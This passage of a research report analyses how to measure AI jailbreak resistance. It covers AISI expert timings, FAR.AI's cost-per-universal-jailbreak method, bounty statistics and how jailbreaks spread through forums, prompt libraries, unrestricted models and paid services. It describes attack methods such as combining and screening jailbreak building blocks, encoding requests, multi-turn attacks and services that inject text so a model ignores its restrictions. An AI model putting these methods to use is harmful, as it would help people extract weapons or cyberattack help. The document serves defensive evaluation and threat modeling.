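Finally, an hour of expert work can involve several people and extensive automation. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. A count of expert hours leaves out the computer's work, and unless the testers specify, it's unclear whether four people working for an hour count as one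 hour or four.

### The AI Security Institute's timings

AISI has published the most useful timings, because the same organisation has tested many models from different companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports universal jailbreaks in every system tested. For biological misuse, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later, roughly a 40-fold rise.

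Xander Davies, who leads the red team, gave more of the team's timings in a talk that month and called time "a pretty rough metric" (Davies 2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date: two leading models six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Type of request: the same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 30 |
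| Provider: recent models, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The 40-fold rise mostly reflects the difference between using a known jailbreak and discovering a new one. The testers spent 10 minutes finding and applying a public technique against the earlier model, but had to invent one for the later model, which took seven hours. If somebody published that new technique, an expert might jailbreak the later model in 10 minutes too. The rise still shows real progress, because attackers could no longer rely on old techniques.

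That progress was also narrow. The model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because companies had built extra defences for biology. FAR.AI found a similar pattern in two versions of Grok. Its expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas tested, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A threat model for someone extorting a hospital should therefore not rely on the time measured for biological misuse.

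Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public competition, AISI found that a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted human attackers. This is some evidence against Panfilov and colleagues' forecast that human jailbreakers will become steadily less effective.

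### Later results

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, expert testers at AISI took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model used tools over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked, because the lab had given it a wrongly configured version.

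AISI tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, in several rounds before its release in July 2026 and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find more like them. AISI's testers had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels, so an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer.

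FAR.AI tested the same model that month and got a very different result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak with an estimated cost below $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, or for Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI's looser definition of "universal" can't explain the difference, because it should have made success easier. AISI's inside access, its testers' skill and OpenAI's fixes between the two tests could all have contributed, but the published results don't show how much each mattered. Either result alone would badly mislead a reader about how secure the model was.

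OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. As evidence, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but it can't be converted into hours of expert work. An expert looks for one technique that works every time, and the average refusal rate over a set of known attacks gives little idea of how long that search would take.

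The series of timings may also have gaps, because AISI depends on companies for access. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no second trends report or newer comparison of expert times.

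### What it means to find nothing

The figure often used to sum up Anthropic's classifier tests, a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, comes from 10,000 prompts that Anthropic generated automatically, not from human red-teaming. Anthropic tried the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers, and about 440 got through even with the classifiers. This is compatible with people failing to find a universal jailbreak, since a prompt that works on one question may fail on another.

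The first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Their successor adds about 1% and, in a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused only 0.05% of harmless requests. In the 1,700 hours of red-teaming, Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours that also produced no universal jailbreak, as SecurityWeek reported. (Anthropic later disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken the model, according to Kovacs.)

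A test that finds nothing can still put a lower limit on the effort needed. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every *T* hours. Then

chance of finding none in *N* hours = e^(−*N*/*T*)

If *T* were 333 hours, a 1,000-hour bounty would find nothing about 5% of the time. So if a 1,000-hour bounty finds nothing, a developer can say with 95% confidence that *T* is at least about 333 hours. In general, the lower bound is about a third of the hours spent, which gives 570 hours for the 1,700-hour test and 1,000 hours for the 3,000-hour one. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, even if the formula's assumptions hold.

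The rate isn't constant in practice. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's public demo, but four people did in the last two. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,640 hours without success by the end of the fifth day. The formula would then have given a *T* of at least 880 hours. Over the next two days, participants averaged one success per 264 hours. People learn as they go, and the cash prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day may have attracted better jailbreakers or made participants try harder.

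A total also hides how little time each person spent. The 3,000 hours in the earlier bounty come to about 16 hours per person, and the 3,700 hours in the demo to about 11. Neither test shows what one determined person could do in six months. Techniques change too. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours testers spent before the method existed are a poor guide to how long an attacker would need with it.

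An unclaimed bounty is good evidence that a casual attacker won't find a universal jailbreak in an evening. It's much weaker evidence that an expert team won't find one, and it doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks that would get an attacker the one answer they care about.

### From expert hours to novice hours

Seven hours, about one working day, would hardly delay an attacker as skilled as AISI's testers, so the value of the safeguards depends mostly on how long less skilled attackers would need. AISI expects a novice to take "far longer" to develop a similar attack, but gives no figure.

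The simplest assumption is that novices are slower by some fixed ratio. If the ratio is 10, seven expert hours become 70 novice hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work. If it is 100, they become 700 hours, or about four months. On Righetti's persistence curve for biological attackers, the number who persist is inversely proportional to the time required. If the same rule holds for jailbreaking, a threat model that uses a ratio of 10 when the true ratio is 100 will overestimate the number of novices who get through by a factor of ten.

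The ratio of novice to expert time probably isn't fixed. A novice might have needed an hour to find the public technique that worked on AISI's earlier model, since searching the internet takes little skill, but might never invent the new technique that the later model required. The ratio would then be 6 for the earlier model and infinite for the later one, and the 40-fold rise in expert time would greatly understate the improvement against novices. A leaked technique or a ready-made toolkit would shrink the ratio again.

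An experiment could replace these guesses. Researchers would recruit complete beginners, hobbyists and professional red-teamers, and give them all the same model, requests and rule for success. Participants would use the ordinary product, with account bans in force and no grader giving them feedback. They would need enough pay to keep trying, perhaps for 40 hours each. Many beginners would fail, so the researchers should report the share of each group that had succeeded after each number of hours. An average time would mislead, because it would either leave out the people who failed or count them as succeeding at the last minute. Repeating the experiment on a weakly defended model and a strongly defended one would show whether the ratio between groups stays the same.

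It would also help to split the beginners at random, so that half could search for published jailbreaks and use attack software while the other half worked without such help. The first group's results would be more useful for most threat modeling purposes, because real novices have the internet. A hundred beginners working 40 hours each would put in 4,000 hours, slightly more than participants spent on Anthropic's week-long demo, so the experiment should be feasible. But if only 2% of beginners could succeed in that time, there would probably be about two successes, and the estimate would be very uncertain.

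Anthropic's demo was close to this experiment in size, and anyone could take part. But Anthropic's account doesn't sort participants by experience or give the hours each group spent. It also gives 339 as both the number of participants and the number who answered the first question, so the total appears to leave out everyone who failed at the start. A conversion to novice hours would need data on those people. AISI's timings can't be used for the conversion either, because they come only from experts.

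Without a measured ratio of novice to expert time, analysts can still use expert hours to compare AI models that the same team tested under the same rules. To draw conclusions about novices, they should state the ratio they assume and try values at least ten times higher and lower. If the conclusion changes, the expert timing alone can't support it.

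## Measuring safeguards in money and attempts

Software can run far more attacks than human experts have time for, and developers charge a known price for every request. Testers can therefore measure safeguards in money or attempts instead of expert hours. Miah and colleagues calculated the average effort per success by dividing the average effort per try by the success rate, and testers can do the same with dollars. If a try costs 20 cents and one in fifty succeeds, a success costs $10 on average.

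A small change in the success rate matters most when the rate is already low. A defence that lowers it from 90% to 80% makes each success 12.5% more expensive, while one that lowers it from 2% to 1% doubles the cost. If every attempt took the same effort, Miah and colleagues' defence would raise the number of attempts per success from about 1.3 to about 6.9. The best rival defence, which let 31.4% of attacks through, would raise the number to about 3.2.

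In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, so they needed about one attempt per success. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

### Repeated attempts

For 54 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. Gray Swan is an AI security company that collects many of its attacks from public competitions. If attempts were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance of at least one break would grow with the number of tries *n* as follows, where *p* is the chance in one attempt:

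chance of a break in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this formula to three models released in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical: chance in one attempt | Tries for an even chance | Biological: chance in one attempt | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |

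Twelve tries would take an amateur an evening. But attempts aren't independent, and the true number could be much higher or lower. If a model always answered 5.7% of harmful requests and never answered the rest, the chance in one attempt would still be 5.7%, but someone who asked a question from the second group would never get an answer. FAR.AI found something close to this when it asked models each harmful question ten times without a jailbreak. The models refused almost every chemistry and explosives question all ten times.

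Success rates also differ between people. In Gray Swan's competition figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. The average participant sent over 1,200, yet only 1,179 people (26%) ever got a break, and those people averaged 133 each.

Many of the others may have quit early. If everyone had stopped after about 11 messages, independent attempts would also have left about three-quarters of them without a successful jailbreak. The totals don't separate people who gave up from people who kept failing, so they can't show how much of the difference came from skill and how much from persistence. Either way, the 2.8% mostly describes a minority of prolific jailbreakers and probably overstates the average newcomer's success rate.

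Attackers can also learn from a refusal, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks over several messages on 15 models. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but the longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% against GPT-5.4. For all three versions of Amazon's Nova, the longer attacks succeeded less often than single messages, which could not happen if each extra message were another independent try.

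The model can also change between attempts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. Most models held steady over the month of tracking, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to 57% in early November. An attacker who failed in October might have found the same model less restrictive a few weeks later.

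Analysts modeling a persistent attacker should look for success rates measured over ten or a hundred tries. Estimates calculated from the rate for one try can be too high or too low.

### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

An attacker with a long project needs a technique that keeps working. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding such a technique for four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The *AI Security Leaderboard* describes the method.

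The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a claim of authority, and 17 change its form, for example by encoding it. The last six are fixed follow-up messages to send after the model's first answer. The blocks can combine in more than 100 million ways.

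The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random from this space, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the expert's advantage came from knowing what to add to those strategies.

The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that stated no purpose but were unlikely to have an innocent one. The other half were openly harmful.

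Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so FAR.AI screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

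Three automated evaluators, all using GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful content. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three. FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers by hand, then rechecked those where it disagreed with the evaluators. The evaluators matched the final labels on 89% of the answers. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

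A miss rate that high makes the 75% cut-off much stricter than it looks. If the errors fell evenly on all answers, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the evaluators missed a third of the real jailbreaks, one that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually fail. Ten jailbreaks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the misses probably fall more on some kinds of answer than others. Still, FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence of safety than the same result in cyber, where the evaluators missed only 11.4%.

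The misses are less likely to explain the good results of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The hand-checked answers included 200 random ones from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the second review none was a real jailbreak.

### What a universal jailbreak cost

FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro among the 1,000 random combinations. Dividing its spending on each model by these counts gives about $58 and $278 per jailbreak. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the expert's 500 combinations. The same two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded none, which suggests that the results are due more to the companies' safeguards than to any one model.

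FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. This claim is stronger than the technical results support, because a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to be counted, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI also calculated the cost more carefully for an attacker who wants just one universal jailbreak in one domain and tests candidates cheaply before spending more on them.

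| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The two methods rank the models in the same order but the domains in different orders. By simple division, cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found anything. The difference between Grok and Claude is therefore a much more reliable basis for a threat model than the difference between Grok's chemical and cyber prices.

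### Building the price from its parts

The price in the table is a product of four terms:

price = price per attempt × samples per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt is the average cost of sending one prompt and receiving the answer, at the developer's published rates.

A candidate is one combination of building blocks, and its samples are the harmful requests the attacker tries it on. The attacker first tries eight. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues up to 103, to make sure the technique is reliable. If *s* is the share of candidates that pass the first screen, then

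samples per candidate = 8 + *s* × (103 − 8)

The figure of 103 tests comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest number of tests needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and at least an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one.

The number of candidates tried is the pool size divided by the number expected to pass both tests. FAR.AI marks down candidates with middling success rates before calculating their chance of passing. As a result, a candidate that succeeded on exactly 75% of requests has a little over a one-in-three chance of passing the second test, while one that succeeded on 80% has about a 97% chance.

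The last term allows for jailbreaks that are minor variations on one idea. FAR.AI measures how alike two candidates are by counting the building blocks they share and dividing by the number that appear in either, after leaving out any blocks that every candidate has. If *m* equally good jailbreaks all overlap by the same share *r*, the correction works out as

correction = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here is an invented example. An attacker has 550 candidates, of which 11 are universal jailbreaks, and each attempt costs $0.05. One candidate in ten passes the first screen, so the attacker uses 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 samples per candidate. With 11 successes among 550, the attacker works through 50 candidates on average. The 11 jailbreaks overlap by 10%, so the correction is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The price is then

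$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50

The correction is the least convincing part of the formula. Someone who draws candidates at random from this pool will need about 50 candidates whether or not the 11 good ones resemble each other, and will spend $43.75. Doubling the price makes sense as an allowance for attackers with a different pool, which might not contain that family of tricks, but the formula is supposed to describe an attacker who has FAR.AI's pool.

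The correction can also hide how weak a model is. If 110 of the 550 candidates worked, with the same overlap, the attacker would need only five candidates per success, but the correction would rise from 2 to 11.9. With the other terms unchanged, the price would fall by only about 40%, even though the model had ten times as many working jailbreaks.

When FAR.AI varied the settings, the ranking of the models never changed, but the dollar amounts did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's median price across the five domains ranged from $285 to $979 as the size of the first screen varied from one sample to 30. These prices are therefore accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

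### When the search finds nothing

If no candidate works, the formula divides by zero and the price becomes infinite, so FAR.AI reports a lower bound instead. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are, and an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a minimum price. The same statistics give a minimum of about 333 hours when a 1,000-hour bounty is unsuccessful.

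An entry of ">$14,200" therefore reflects how hard FAR.AI searched. The true price might be $15,000 or $15 million, or there might be no universal jailbreak of this kind. The entry is the same for every model and domain where the search failed, although the models' prices differ, and it stays the same for an attacker who skips the cheap first screen. It seems to be a common ceiling, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better defended.

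The assumed cost of testing makes a large difference here. FAR.AI's totals imply that it spent about $4 to $5 per random combination on the two weaker models. At that rate, 333 combinations would cost less than $2,000.

The bound also applies only to combinations of these 67 blocks. AISI's experts, who had inside information and could adapt their attacks, did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

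### The price of skill

FAR.AI tested random and expert-chosen combinations against the same models, so its counts provide a rare measurement of how much prompting skill helps. The shares below are the reported number of universal jailbreaks divided by the number of combinations tested.

| Model | Random: universal jailbreaks out of 1,000 | Share | Expert: universal jailbreaks out of 500 | Share | Increase |
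|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77% | 12-fold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46% | 26-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker choosing at random would have to try about 56 combinations to find a universal jailbreak, while the expert would have to try about two. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random attacker's worked in only one.

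The saving in money is smaller. However well an attacker chooses the winning candidate, being as sure of it as the formula requires takes 103 tests, which cost $5.15 at $0.05 each. When random search costs $58, even a perfect choice can save no more than $58, which would hardly change who could afford to attack. On the two strong models, the expert's judgment gave no benefit. So this kind of skill seems to matter most for models in between, where random search is expensive but some combinations still work. None of FAR.AI's four models clearly fits this description.

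The expert succeeded more often than random search but mostly exploited the same weaknesses. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares the average success rates of the two approaches across ten pairs of model and domain, five each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. A developer could therefore use cheap random testing to learn where an expert would have the most success, though not how much. The results agree partly because both approaches used the same 67 blocks, and an expert who could invent new blocks might find quite different weaknesses.

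Knowing how to test cheaply was valuable too. FAR.AI calculated that an attacker who gives every candidate the full test without screening it first would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about $6,200 instead of $581 for a cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the domains where FAR.AI found jailbreaks, skipping the screen made them roughly five to eleven times as expensive. Most people could learn this skill in a minute, so a threat model shouldn't assume that attackers lack it.

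One red-teamer chose all 500 combinations, and another might have done much better or worse. The red-teamer chose them for general use, and FAR.AI expects that tailoring them to a particular model or domain would have produced more jailbreaks.

The unskilled attacker in this comparison isn't a true novice either, because although random search needs no judgment about what works, someone with considerable judgment had already selected and adapted the 67 blocks. The 12-fold and 26-fold increases therefore measure only the last part of an expert's contribution, and the full difference between a beginner and an expert is probably larger.

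### Costs outside the price

FAR.AI calculates its prices on the assumption that the attacker already has its toolkit, and it presents them as a way to compare models rather than as what anyone would pay. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person can find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes of searching, but turning them into working software takes longer. FAR.AI had to rewrite most of them because it expects developers to have blocked the exact public versions. If building a similar toolkit took 200 hours and the attacker valued an hour at $50 (both numbers are invented), the toolkit would cost $10,000 and the $58 would add little to the total. If someone shared a finished toolkit, $58 would be close to the whole cost.

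The formula also has no term for getting caught. In the invented example above, the attacker sends 17.5 × 50 × 2 = 1,750 harmful requests to spend $87.50. Suppose the developer bans an account after 25 such requests and a new account costs $5. The attacker then needs 70 accounts, which cost $350, or four times as much as the requests. Identity checks would raise the cost further, and some attackers would give up after their first ban. For a closely monitored service, the number of attempts is therefore often a better measure of difficulty than the price.

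Other omissions make the models look safer than they are. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and adjusts the next attempt. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Adaptive attacks cost far more to run, but they can be especially effective against well-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no known price.

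The evaluators also judged answers on specific, relevant detail without checking whether they were correct, and a confident wrong answer can have plenty of detail. FAR.AI argues that this limitation is unlikely to change the comparison between models, partly because recent research found that jailbreaks damage the abilities of stronger models less. That argument is reasonable for ranking models, but someone who pays $102 for a chemical jailbreak may still need an expert to tell whether its advice is good.

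### Public standards and scores

FAR.AI turned the same set of attacks into a pass-or-fail test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably elicits operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Every defence the standard requires is publicly documented and already used by other developers.

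A fail is far more informative than a pass. If a model fails, people with modest programming ability can probably use public material to get dangerous help from it, and a threat model should treat its safeguards as a minor obstacle for them. The threat model should also assume that attackers may switch to such a model after a better-protected one refuses. A model that passes has withstood a fixed list of older techniques, which suggests some protection against novices who copy templates and much less against someone who can adapt.

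These scores go out of date quickly. FAR.AI's July prices came before Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's $278 is not a valid estimate for its successors. Gray Swan's November figures are more current for those models, but they measure single breaks rather than universal jailbreaks, and there is no way to convert one into the other. Large differences between models remain. In Gray Swan's latest competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest.

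The Safety Index, a newer score, is less suited to threat modeling. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced it on 1 December. The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. It averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Counting answers to harmless requests makes sense for a company choosing a product, since a model that refused everything would be useless.

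Of the two rates in that average, an attacker cares only about how often the model refuses harmful requests. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80. A model that refuses 75% and answers 90% also scores 80, but it lets through two and a half times as many harmful requests. The relevant figure in the index for a threat model is therefore the refusal rate under attack. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, as an attacker running a private copy would use them, so their scores already assume that the attacker has removed the classifiers.

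## How jailbreaks reach people who could not have found them

Most participants in Gray Swan's competitions never got past a model's safeguards, but outside a competition they could have used a technique someone else had found. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text or software, so its finder can easily share it with any number of people. Others often test it, explain it or build it into a tool, so later users need less prompting skill.

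### From a private group to a packaged tool

Some jailbreaks start in a small group, such as an invitation-only chat server. Members can read the discussion around a technique and ask for help when it fails, so they need less skill than the person who found it, but they have to get into the group. Some groups also try to keep their techniques private. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced one family of similar jailbreaks that took 109 days to spread from a private chat platform to websites and 142 days to reach a public forum. Users of these jailbreaks had asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid detection.

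Extremists share techniques in the same way. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, saw supporters of extremist groups swapping prompts and links to whole chatbot conversations, planning together how to get the answers they wanted, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A link to a whole conversation is more useful to a beginner than a single prompt because it also shows what to write after a refusal.

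Anyone can read the jailbreaks on a public forum, but readers have to find out for themselves which ones work. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, and comments on the posts were often about whether the prompt worked. A beginner needs patience and enough judgment to tell a useful answer from a vague one.

Users of a prompt library vote for the prompts that work, which spares others much of the sorting, and each prompt has a gap for the user's own request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) reconstructs the history of one library, now defunct, from 188 archived copies made in 2023. It estimates which prompts people used on a given day by assuming that novices choose in proportion to a prompt's total votes, and experienced users in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. Suppose an old prompt has 900 votes and has stopped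 gaining any, while a new one has 100 and gains ten a day. Under this assumption, 90% of novices pick the old prompt and all the experienced users pick the new one. The developer has also had longer to block the old prompt. Nobody observed these choices directly, but if the assumption is roughly right, novices tend to start using a jailbreak later than experienced users do.

People who use a packaged tool no longer handle the prompt at all. The tool may be attack software with the jailbreak built in, or an open-weight model that someone has already altered. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, had counted 6,644 openly published models labeled as unrestricted. People and programs downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, or about 3,300 times per model. The number of users is unknown because one user can download a model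 many times. Users still need to be able to run the model they download.

| Where the user gets the jailbreak | Prompting skill still needed | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private group | Low to moderate, since members can help | An invitation |
| Public forum | Low | Patience to find a post that still works |
| Prompt library | Very low | A model that has not blocked the prompt |
| Packaged tool | Little or none | Ability to install and run software |
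| Paid service | None while the service works | Money, and willingness to deal with criminals |

Older kinds of cybercrime developed in a similar way. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how skilled hackers first built tools for themselves, then sold them to other people. These customers needed so much help using the tools that sellers eventually made more money by running the tools for them.

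### Prompting skill at a monthly price

Sellers now offer jailbroken AI as a service too. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes one seller that advertises on the open web and claims to have its own unrestricted model. ThreatDown found a list of the seller's suppliers in the code that its website sends to visitors' browsers. Grok, SpaceXAI's model, handled all the ordinary chats, and models from other companies handled some special tasks. The operators added text to each request to make the model ignore its restrictions. They charged $12.99 to $99 a month, or ten cents a message.

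A customer of this service pays instead of learning to jailbreak. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for chemical misuse on Grok 4.5 at $102 for someone who already had its toolkit. The service's cheapest paid plan costs about an eighth of that for the first month and requires no toolkit. But nobody has published a test of whether the service would meet FAR.AI's standard of success, so the customer may be getting something worse.

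A beginner who copied a prompt from a forum is stuck once the developer blocks it, but the operators of a subscription service can find another, and they have paying customers to keep. However, every customer depends on the same few supplier accounts, so a supplier that identified those accounts could cut off everyone at once. ThreatDown points out that each supplier sees only part of the operation. The payment company, for example, sees a payment but not what the customer bought. SpaceXAI is better placed than the others to detect the service because the requests pass through its model. Its rules ban jailbreaking and the resale of Grok's answers, according to SiliconANGLE, but it had not said publicly whether it had acted against the service.

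ThreatDown, which sells security products, probably overstates the case when it says that such services give frontier AI to anyone, whatever their skill. The customers were probably using an older model, since the code listed versions of Grok 3 and FAR.AI had already tested Grok 4.5 the month before. The chatbot identified itself as Grok 4, but ThreatDown treats such answers as only suggestive. The site also claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight per user. The seller could have invented these figures, but if they are true, few customers were doing sustained work with the service.

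Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) had already reported a similar wrapper around Grok, posted on a crime forum in February 2025, and put the price of this kind of access at 60 euros a month. Trend Micro examined a $300-a-month service whose developer claimed to run custom-built models on private servers. The services' allowances differ too much to compare their prices, but in 2026 a person with no prompting skill could buy some kind of jailbroken access for the price of a streaming subscription.

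### Prompt sharing in 2023 and since

In the best-known count of jailbreaks shared in the first year after ChatGPT's release, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most posters seem to have been amateurs, but 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models. A few persistent people can thus supply many casual users. Shared jailbreaks also became easier to find. Most appeared on forums and chat platforms until August 2023, but from September, websites that collect prompts contributed over 75% of them.

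The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families circulated for 42 days and involved two accounts, while the 11 larger ones circulated for 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The durations measure how long people kept posting versions of a jailbreak. A prompt may have stopped working long before people stopped sharing it, or kept working long afterwards.

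Many of the prompts worked very well at first. Shen and colleagues tried 55 prompts from the larger families on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, compared with 41.0% when they asked the questions directly. The rate for direct questions was high because the set included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered. For questions about illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. Less popular prompts worked nearly as well as popular ones. A sample of 129 from the smaller families averaged 64.4%, and 16 of those succeeded more than 95% of the time, so a developer who blocked only the famous jailbreaks would have left many others working.

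By November 2023, the average for the larger families had fallen to 10.3%. In 2026, old techniques of this kind worked about one time in 590 on Opus 4.8 in Franco's tests, and about one time in three on open-weight models in Maple and colleagues' tests. These studies used different questions and judges, so we can't use them to calculate a single figure for the decline. A beginner with an old template probably gains more today from choosing a weak model than from choosing a better template.

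New jailbreaks can still work on more than one company's products. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a fairly simple prompt that had made ChatGPT produce forbidden images also worked on Grok.

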